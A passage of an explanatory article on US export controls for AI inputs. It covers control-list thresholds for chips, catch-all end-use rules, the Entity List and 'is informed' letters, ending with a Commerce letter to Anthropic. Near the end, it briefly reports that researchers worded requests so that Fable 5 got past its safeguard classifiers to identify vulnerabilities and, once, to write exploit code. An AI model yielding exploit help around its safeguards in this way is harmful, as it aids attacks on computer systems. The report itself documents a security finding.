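# Controlling and monitoring AI inputs that are not on export control lists

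## What is a control list, and which inputs to AI fall outside it?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which are civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the inputs needed to build artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with the fastest processors and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, says their purpose is to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military.

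A control list, the main instrument of export control, is a published catalogue of items that need an export licence, usually defined by technical measurements. Many AI inputs are not on it, including slower chips, many parts of chipmaking machines, and the text and images used to train models. Governments address some of these gaps through rules about the buyer or intended use, letters to individual companies, and requests that industry report what it sees.

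### How a list entry works

The US control list is the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps it inside a larger body of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The authority for the list comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

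Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production and test equipment, and the last three digits for the particular entry. The letter A means finished equipment and components, D means software, and E means technology, in the sense of know-how. So 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, covers a kind of electronic component, and 4E091, discussed below, covered a kind of computer know-how.

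The text under a code is mostly numerical thresholds. One paragraph of 3B001, as copied in the IT distributor Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, covers machines that fire silicon ions into a wafer. It applies if the beam energy is at least 20 keV, the beam current is at least 10 mA, and the wafer is at 600 °C or hotter. A machine that reaches only 19 keV is outside that paragraph. Entries also have notes that exclude some items. The same page covers automatic systems that pass wafers between different tools in a vacuum, but excludes robots "specially designed" for processing wafers in parallel.

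An exporter first checks whether the EAR apply to an item. They apply to goods made in the United States and, under BIS's foreign direct product rules, to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The exporter then classifies the item, normally on its own, and checks whether the item's control list entry requires a licence for the destination country.

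That last step can take more than reading one table. Entry 3A090 contains a small table that ties its paragraphs to destinations, and a correction in the Federal Register (2025) changed one cell from "RS applies to the entire entry, except 3A090.a" to "RS applies to 3A090.a". (RS is "regional stability", the legal reason for the control.) Another section of the EAR already stated the right rule, but an exporter who read only the table could have concluded that the strongest chips were exempt.

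As of December 2026, exporting the strongest AI chips to three groups of countries requires a licence. One group is the countries under a US arms embargo, which the EAR call Country Group D:5 and which include China. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties.

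Licence requirements also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for sales to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the office taking delivery is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May 2026 after exporters asked whether it still applied. A German university can buy an advanced chip without a licence, but the German subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot. A Malaysian telephone company also needs a licence, while the Malaysian branch of an American firm does not if the exporter files a report.

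Goods that require an export licence can still be exported if the licence is granted. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau's regulations require applicants to attach a purchase order and state the total computing power of the shipment. The bureau generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity on the purchase order.

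An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list is classified as EAR99. Most ordinary merchandise is EAR99 and needs no licence for most destinations, unless a catch-all control applies because of the use or the user. Published information, by contrast, is generally not subject to the EAR at all. A processor too slow for 3A090 may still fall under 3A991, but that entry by itself requires a licence for only a few heavily sanctioned destinations. China is not one of them, so the listing by itself makes practically no difference to trade with China.

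### What entry 3A090 measures

Entry 3A090 defines an advanced chip by two quantities. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists mostly of this step. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying by it puts low-precision and high-precision arithmetic on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

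The other quantity relates that power to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The density test uses chip area in square millimetres, counting only logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without this test, a buyer could match the computing power of a listed chip by combining several smaller chips that were each just as efficient.

Paragraph 3A090.a, the stricter of the two for processors, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A note exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

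Nvidia's H100, the processor behind many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, makes a convenient example. The version for large servers performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (Nvidia also advertises twice that, but the larger number assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, and the entry counts only the ordinary "dense" rate.)

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 19.4

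Both results are about 3.3 times the limits in 3A090.a. The two ratios match because a chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a density of exactly 5.92 would measure 811 mm², almost the H100's area. The TPP figure also agrees with a TechCrunch estimate, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

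These formulas are the simplified version. The October 2022 entry was harder to apply, and commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could understand the whole rule and that smaller firms would stop lawful sales to be safe. One commenter estimated that tens of millions of components, programs and other items would need marking or analysis. In its 2023 rule, BIS denied that the rules were so complex but rewrote 3A090 to make the calculation easier. It argued against a six-month delay, saying this would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking tools and parts. Any published list has this problem because the people it targets can read it too.

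The formulas also depend on honest inputs, and a contract manufacturer may know little about the chip a customer has asked it to make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that rule, as Morrison Foerster describe it, factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced logic chips are listed under 3A090.a unless they can overcome the presumption, and in November 2026 BIS reduced the ways of overcoming it for some designers.

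### Which inputs are outside the list

An input can fall outside the list because no entry describes it, and training data is the clearest example. No ECCN covers a large collection of web pages, and writing one would require finding a measurable property that separates dangerous collections from harmless ones.

An input can also be of a kind that the list describes but fall below the limit. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,300 on 800 mm² of silicon has a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is too low for one half of 3A090.b and its density is too low for the other, so the entry does not cover it, even though it would be quite useful for running AI models. Chip companies can do this calculation before they design a chip, and Nvidia has done so for the Chinese market.

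An input may also fall outside the list because it is a service. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the movement of commodities, software and technology. A customer who rents time on a remote computer receives none of these, even if the computer's chips are on the list. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the older official advice that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

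The remedy depends on why an input is not controlled by the list. If it falls below a threshold, BIS can lower the threshold. If no entry covers it, BIS has to write one, with a definition that exporters can apply. It is doubtful whether a list is the right tool for services, and in November 2026 BIS chose an end-use control for rented computing power instead of a list entry.

Here is how the main inputs stood under the US list in December 2026.

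| Input | Status | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Partly listed | 3A090.a and .b above the thresholds; slower chips in 3A991 or EAR99 |
| Memory | Partly listed | High-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits beside AI chips, in 3A090.c; ordinary server memory has no comparable control |
| Servers and networking | Partly listed | Computers containing listed chips in 4A090 and in ".z" paragraphs of other entries; most switches and cables outside the AI entries |
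| Chipmaking tools and parts | Partly listed | Tools that meet the numbers in entries such as 3B001; many parts and older tools outside them |
| Chip design software | Partly listed | 3D006 for software to design chips with the newest transistor structure; most other design software under lighter entries |
| Rented computing power | Unlisted | A service; an end-use control has applied above 12 million TPP since November 2026 |
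| Training data | Unlisted | No entry, unless the data itself contains controlled technology |
| Model outputs | Unlisted | No entry, with the same exception |
| Model weights | Unlisted | Entry 4E091 removed in November 2026 |

"Partly listed" is the most common status, and the boundary between listed and unlisted items in those rows keeps moving. The memory row dates from December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same rule clarified the controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program the customer may already have. The ".z" paragraphs date from 2023. A server with encryption functions belongs in an encryption entry, and BIS had tried to cover such servers with a general phrase about any other item that met the limits of 3A090. It replaced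 the phrase with a ".z" paragraph in each of nine entries, so that exporters could find the control in the entry for their product.

### The short life of the model-weights entry

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the weights are in a sense the finished product of all the other inputs. They were on the control list for 22 months.

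The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned a worldwide licensing system for chips, but it also created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for certain closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even above 10^26 operations. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could export their weights without a licence except to embargoed destinations.

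This list entry was unusual because, while an engineer can measure a chip's speed directly, a file of model weights is poor evidence of how much computation went into training the model. BIS would have depended on the developer's records. The entry also exempted models weaker than the best open one, so the real threshold would have risen whenever somebody released a stronger open model, without any decision by BIS.

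Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a lawyer's commentary from May 2025, explains that under the rule, certain services cloud companies provided to Chinese customers would be presumed to be an unauthorised export of 4E091 weights. By listing the weights, BIS also indirectly restricted renting out the computers used to produce them.

None of the AI Diffusion Rule came into use. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but firms had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and the new administration told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. The announcement did not repeal it, however. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Commerce had taken none of the steps a repeal requires, so the control list entry was still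 law. GAO also concluded that the policy of blanket non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The interval did some harm to a control unrelated to weights. The Diffusion Rule had moved the older licence requirement for restricted-country companies into its new worldwide provision, at least for the strongest chips. When BIS stopped enforcing that provision, exporters had reason to wonder whether the old requirement still applied, and BIS had to answer that question in its May 2026 guidance.

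On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), stating that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Holland & Knight, this removed 4E091, several licence exceptions, and the foreign direct product rule that had extended 4E091 to weights produced abroad. BIS kept a few provisions, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

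Closed model weights therefore match no entry on the control list today. If the EAR apply to them at all, the weights are presumably EAR99, and whether a developer needs a licence to send them abroad depends on who will receive them and for what purpose.

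## How can an item on no list still need a licence?

An EAR99 classification means only that a product's technical properties do not call for a licence. Part 744 of the EAR also contains catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. In most cases, these controls apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of the restricted use. They can also apply to listed goods that would otherwise need no licence for the destination, such as a 3A991 processor going to China.

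### From weapons programmes to chip plants

During the 1980s Iraq bought much of the equipment for its chemical weapons and missile programmes from Western companies. A good deal of it was ordinary industrial machinery that was not on any control list. In December 1990 George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, and from 1991 US exporters needed a licence for any item, listed or not, if they knew the buyer would use it for chemical or biological weapons or for missiles.

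Those rules remain in Part 744, alongside a similar one on nuclear weapons. Congress has since extended the idea to people. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the President to control what Americans do in connection with such weapons. An American engineer may therefore need a licence to work on a foreign missile even if no American part is exported.

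The table shows the main restricted end uses in Part 744 and the items that each rule covers when the buyer is in China.

| End use or end user | Items that need a licence for China |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons | Any item subject to the EAR |
| Military | Only items in a supplement to Part 744, all with list entries |
| Military intelligence | Any item subject to the EAR |
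| Supercomputers | Chips and computers in certain entries, including 3A991 |
| Production of advanced-node chips | Any item subject to the EAR |

The military rule, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers every item subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only the goods in the supplement for China. A seller could therefore ship an EAR99 item to an ordinary unit of the Chinese army without breaking this particular rule. The rule's definitions are broad, however. A military end use includes anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair or production of a weapon, and a private company is a military end user if its work is intended to support such uses. BIS extended the rule to military end users in China in its *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), and warned that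 exporters would need to be more diligent because civilian and military industry there are so closely integrated. BIS publishes a list of military end users, but it is not exhaustive, so an exporter still has to judge whether an unlisted Chinese customer is one.

BIS added a stricter rule for military intelligence in January 2021 because the 2018 Act specifically names foreign military intelligence services. The rule covers everything, even EAR99 office equipment.

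The two rules closest to AI date from October 2022, when BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. One concerns supercomputers, which the EAR define as systems able to perform at least 100 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A 3A991 chip bound for China needs a licence if the exporter knows it will go into a supercomputer there. An EAR99 cable for the same machine does not, because the rule covers only the entries it names.

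The other rule concerns advanced-node chips. These are logic chips with non-planar transistors or made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, flash memory with 128 layers or more, and the denser kinds of working memory. According to BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows that a facility making advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country will use the item to develop or produce chips. The rule applies even if the item will only help to make older chips in the same building. BIS treats two buildings as one facility if a bridge or tunnel joins them, unless the exporter or the plant has obtained an official opinion that the building receiving the item does not make advanced chips. The rule does not cover assembly, testing or packaging that leaves the chip's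 technology level unchanged.

When an exporter knows that a plant makes chips but cannot find out which kind, a narrower rule applies. It covers the production equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 (electronics) of the list, even where the entry alone would not require a licence for China. It does not cover EAR99 goods.

BIS applies a presumption of denial to most applications under these two rules. It applies a presumption of approval if the plant belongs to a company from the United States or certain allied countries and no Chinese company has a majority stake.

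### What an exporter "knows"

All of this except the Entity List, which identifies parties by name, depends on the word "knowledge". Under the EAR, knowledge of a circumstance includes certainty, near-certainty and, as quoted on NYU's compliance blog, "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer such awareness when a person consciously disregards facts they know or wilfully avoids learning facts. The phrases "reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same definition.

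So "reason to know" differs slightly from the ordinary negligence test. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, whereas the EAR require that the particular exporter was aware, although BIS may prove this from circumstances. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition and replacing the words "high probability", but the old wording still stands. No one has defined "high probability" as a percentage.

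*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains how exporters should act under this standard. An exporter first looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination or use. If it sees none, it may rely on what the customer has told it and has no duty to check. If it sees one, it must make inquiries and then reconsider everything it has learned. It can go ahead with the sale if it finds a good explanation. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, usually in a licence application, because going ahead risks a finding that it had knowledge all along.

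A shipping clerk might notice the older red flags, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a customer declining the free installation that comes with a machine. BIS has since added examples specific to chipmaking. One is a plant that claims to make only older chips but orders equipment it would need only for advanced ones. Another is a company whose website, before the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022, advertised an ability to make advanced-node chips. A company that removed such claims afterwards may have done so to avoid the controls.

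The guidance also bars deliberate ignorance, or "self-blinding". A firm may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty. Management also cannot defend itself by saying that only a junior employee had the information, since BIS can attribute what one employee knows to the whole firm.

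For years this fuller definition mattered less in practice than on paper. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), one BIS settlement that year was based on what the exporter had reason to know, including awareness of a high probability, and not just on actual knowledge. The article calls this an escalation, which BIS guidance had foreshadowed since July 2024. BIS went further in its November 2026 rule on data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer's failure to provide enough information is itself a red flag under that rule, and the seller is presumed to have knowledge. The general guidance allows a seller to proceed if it has received no adverse information, but a chip seller whose data-centre customer will not answer questions may not proceed unless it resolves the doubt some other way.

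### Buyers the government has named

The Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals, removes most of this guesswork. Each entry states which items need a licence, and often that means every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. The requirement applies whenever the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, regardless of what the item is for or what the seller knew. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the list.

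Listing companies by name leaves gaps, however. Under the standard now in force, the restrictions on a listed company extend to its branches but not to a subsidiary that is "legally distinct", as DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls* (2025) explains. A listed company can therefore order through a separate firm that it sets up or buys. BIS treats some signs of this as red flags, such as a new customer that shares senior engineers with a listed company or asks for a part that the supplier had designed for one. But a red flag only obliges the seller to inquire, not to get a licence as a listing would.

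BIS tried to close the gap in September 2025 with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which exporters know as the Affiliates Rule. Any foreign entity that listed parties own 50% or more would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners. Indirect holdings count, and separate holdings are added together, so a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. The rule extends to parties on the Military End-User List and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

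The Affiliates Rule would still affect sellers when listed parties own less than 50% of a customer. Under a new red flag, an exporter who knows that a customer has a listed owner would have "an affirmative duty" to establish the percentage owned. If it could not, it would have to obtain a licence where the owner's listing calls for one. This departs from the older principle that an exporter may generally rely on what a customer tells it.

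The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, after a wider trade agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS did not revise the text or consider the public comments on it. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Until then, the legal status of a listed company's subsidiary depends partly on trade diplomacy unrelated to what the subsidiary makes.

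### Goods made in other countries

A catch-all applies only to items subject to the EAR. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content (25% for most destinations) or if it falls under a foreign direct product rule.

Each foreign direct product rule has two tests, one for how a product was made and one for where or to whom it is going. The clearest example for unlisted goods is the rule that BIS wrote for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Under this rule, a simple chip made in Asia that matches no list entry becomes subject to the EAR, and its sale needs a US licence, if the factory's essential equipment is itself the product of certain American technology and the seller knows that Huawei will receive the chip. American design software and production tools are so common that the manufacturing test excludes few modern chips.

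Other versions cover only particular goods. BIS added two for chipmaking machines in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). One depends on the destination, and the other on whether the buyer's Entity List entry has a Footnote 5 marker. BIS tells sellers to treat any foreign machine of the relevant type as a possible match if it contains even one chip, presumably because that chip was probably made with American technology.

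### One valve, three buyers

Suppose a US manufacturer sells a stainless steel vacuum valve for a few hundred dollars. The valve has no list entry, so it is EAR99. Three customers in China order the same model.

The first order comes from a university laboratory that studies metal surfaces. The university is not on the Entity List, and nothing in the order suggests weapons or military intelligence, so the seller can ship without a licence. If the seller learned that the laboratory also did some work for the navy, the military end-use rule still would not apply, because for China it covers only the items in the supplement. But the seller would have reason to check whether military intelligence or missile work was involved, since those rules cover any item.

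The second order comes from a company on the Entity List whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR. The seller needs a licence, even if the company wants the valve for a food-packaging machine. A seller who ships without one breaks the rule, whether or not they checked the list. If the order came from a legally distinct, wholly owned subsidiary, the parent's listing would not create a licence requirement today, but it would if the Affiliates Rule came back into force.

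The third customer is a plant that makes advanced-node chips and is not on the Entity List. The valve will go into the vacuum line of an etching machine, which removes material from the wafer. If the seller knows this, it needs a licence, and BIS will presume that it should refuse the application. If the seller knows that the customer makes chips but cannot tell how advanced they are, a narrower rule applies. That rule covers Category 3 goods but no EAR99 valves, so the seller needs no licence, provided it really does not know. If its technician has visited the site and seen a covered bridge to the building next door, where the advanced production lines are, the seller has a red flag to resolve. If it ships without resolving it, BIS may say that it knew.

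If a Japanese competitor sells a valve that does the same job as the one in the third sale and needs no US licence, BIS reviews the American seller's application case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial. By including this provision in the rule, BIS in effect concedes that refusing an American firm achieves little when the plant can order the same part from somebody else.

### The same requirement by two legal routes

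The Entity List order and the chip-plant order differ in what BIS would have to prove. A licence requirement can also switch from one kind of proof to the other while covering the same goods and buyers, as the requirement for restricted-country companies did.

The requirement began as an end-user control in section 744.23, so an exporter violated it only by acting with knowledge. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the strongest chips into section 742.6, which contains the licence requirements that follow from the control list. When the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it was still enforcing the requirement, it cited section 742.6. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that liability under that section is strict, so the exporter's knowledge is irrelevant.

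Suppose a seller ships servers full of H100 chips to a data-centre company in Europe, and the buyer has used forged documents to hide that its ultimate parent, two holding companies up, is in Shanghai. Under section 744.23, the seller has done nothing wrong if there were no red flags. Under section 742.6, it has exported without a required licence, and BIS can impose a civil penalty, although careful checks would count in the seller's favour when BIS sets the amount. A criminal conviction requires wilful conduct under either section. The weaker chips in 3A090.b still fall under section 744.23, so shipping those to the same customer without red flags would not have broken the rules.

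Strict liability also creates problems for whoever has the chips afterwards. General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store or service an item if they know that an earlier shipment of it broke the rules. Strict liability may mean that many earlier shipments broke the rules, including ones that everybody believed lawful at the time. BIS responded in the May guidance by telling bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice".

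The requirement seems to have moved again. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the worldwide licence requirement it had relied on in May. The National Law Review's commentary places the older control in section 744.23, and WilmerHale cites the same section for the requirement already in force. If they are right, the seller's knowledge matters again for sales in most of Europe. It still does not matter for sales in China or Malaysia, where the destination itself triggers a licence requirement.

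### Are catch-alls a good way to control unlisted goods?

Supporters say catch-alls do not go out of date. Officials can write a list entry only for a product they understand, while the advanced-node rule covers even a valve that nobody has invented yet. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by redesigning the valve, as chip companies can avoid a listed threshold by designing just below it. Catch-alls also leave harmless trade alone. If BIS put all vacuum valves on the control list with a licence requirement for China, the university laboratory would have to wait for a licence along with the chip plant.

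Catch-alls can also become outdated, because several contain thresholds. "Advanced-node" depends on nanometres and layers, "supercomputer" on petaflops and cubic feet, and BIS had to revise its definition of advanced memory in December 2024. But these thresholds describe the buyer's plant or machine, and rebuilding a chip plant to avoid a threshold is much harder than redesigning a component. A buyer can more easily conceal what its plant makes, so the main weakness of catch-alls is usually a lack of information about the buyer.

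One objection to a catch-all is the burden it puts on sellers, who become responsible for detecting forbidden uses. A firm that sells valves has no satellites or informants, and may not be able to read Chinese. Ownership rules add to the work. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned in *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* that the Affiliates Rule would require comprehensive ownership analyses and make compliance slower and more complicated. Small firms may respond by refusing all Chinese customers, including the university.

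A seller who sees no red flags has no general duty to investigate, and where the government knows more than the seller, BIS can name the buyer on the Entity List or send the seller a letter about a particular customer. But a sale can need a licence even without a listing or a letter. BIS states in both the military and the chipmaking rules that exporters must comply even if nobody has notified them, so the seller still has to judge the cases the government has missed.

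Critics also worry that if liability depends on knowledge, a firm that studies its customers closely takes on more legal risk than one that merely fills orders. The bar on self-blinding covers firms that deliberately avoid the truth, but it does little about firms that are simply not curious. Strict liability would give those firms a reason to look, but it would also penalise sellers whose customers had deceived them. The presumption in the data-centre rule is a compromise, since it penalises sellers who accept a customer's silence but not those who believe a convincing lie.

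Knowledge-based rules work best for large machines, many of which are on the control list anyway, and worst for small unlisted parts, which have no other control unless the buyer is on the Entity List. A company that sells large chipmaking machines customises them, installs them and sends engineers to maintain them, so it usually knows which building they are in and what is made there. For this reason, BIS treats an order for such a machine from a distributor with no factory as a red flag, since the supplier would normally know the final user. Valves are routinely sold through distributors, and the manufacturer may never learn where they end up.

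## What happens when one company is told by letter that it needs a licence?

When BIS knows more about a sale than the seller does, it can send an "is informed" letter, telling that one company it now needs a licence for a named item, customer or use. Suppose a chip plant in China hides its advanced production lines so well that no visiting technician could notice them. A valve maker that supplies the plant breaks no rule, because it does not know of the restricted use. After BIS sends it a letter about the plant, shipping the same valve without a licence is a violation, whatever the valve maker believes about the plant.

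### Where the power comes from

Most of the catch-all controls in Part 744 contain a paragraph that lets BIS notify a company individually that it needs a licence. The paragraph in the military-intelligence rule lets BIS require one for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country) of any item subject to the EAR" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a restricted use or user. The power dates back to at least 2001, when BIS was called the Bureau of Export Administration. A copy of that year's regulations on the website cr.yp.to has a similar paragraph in the nuclear rule.

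BIS judges the risk itself and does not have to show that the customer intends anything forbidden or that the seller suspected it. An official may give the notice orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days.

A letter binds its recipient as soon as it arrives. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes this speed to letters not going through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites public comment. That is only part of the explanation, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from that procedure, and BIS often publishes rules that take effect within days. Officials also have to write a published rule so that it works for every exporter, whereas a letter only has to make sense to the company that receives it, and other departments normally review a rule before it is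 published.

BIS does not publish the letters, probably in part because a letter may name a suspected customer, who would change suppliers on reading it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and they often precede broader public restrictions. Recipients do talk about the letters, however, and a publicly traded company has to tell its shareholders about anything that will seriously reduce its sales. Most of what outsiders know about the letters comes from these shareholder disclosures and from leaks.

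### Letters about chips, tools and design software

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. The requirement extended to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales to China might need licences. Its rival AMD received a notice that stopped sales of its MI250 chip to China. Six weeks later, BIS published the first version of entry 3A090, which covered chips based on the same two properties.

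Chipmaking tools went through the same sequence. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Commerce had written to the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials about equipment for Chinese plants that made chips finer than 14 nanometres. The October 2022 rule then put a similar restriction on all exporters. In November 2024 Commerce wrote to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, after researchers found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors. Two months later BIS issued a public rule requiring factories to presume that certain advanced logic chips are listed.

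On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the limits in list entry 3A090. A few days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. It said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. BIS did not turn the requirement into a list entry that year. In July officials assured Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August they began to do so.

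In May 2025 BIS wrote to the main suppliers of chip design software. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Both companies needed a licence to supply customers in China with software and technology in 3D991 and 3E991, two entries that normally restrict very little trade with China. BIS cited the risk of military use, but it withdrew the letters on 2 July, soon after Washington and Beijing agreed a trade truce. The timing suggests that the letters were at least partly a means of bargaining.

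### The letter to Anthropic

These companies all send their customers a chip, a machine or a program. In June 2026 Commerce used the same kind of letter for AI models that stay on servers their developer controls.

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

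After the government learned of the Amazon report, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter, which it received at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Spencer Fane's commentary, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

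Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access while it was evaluating the models. Licensing each foreign user separately was hardly practical for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

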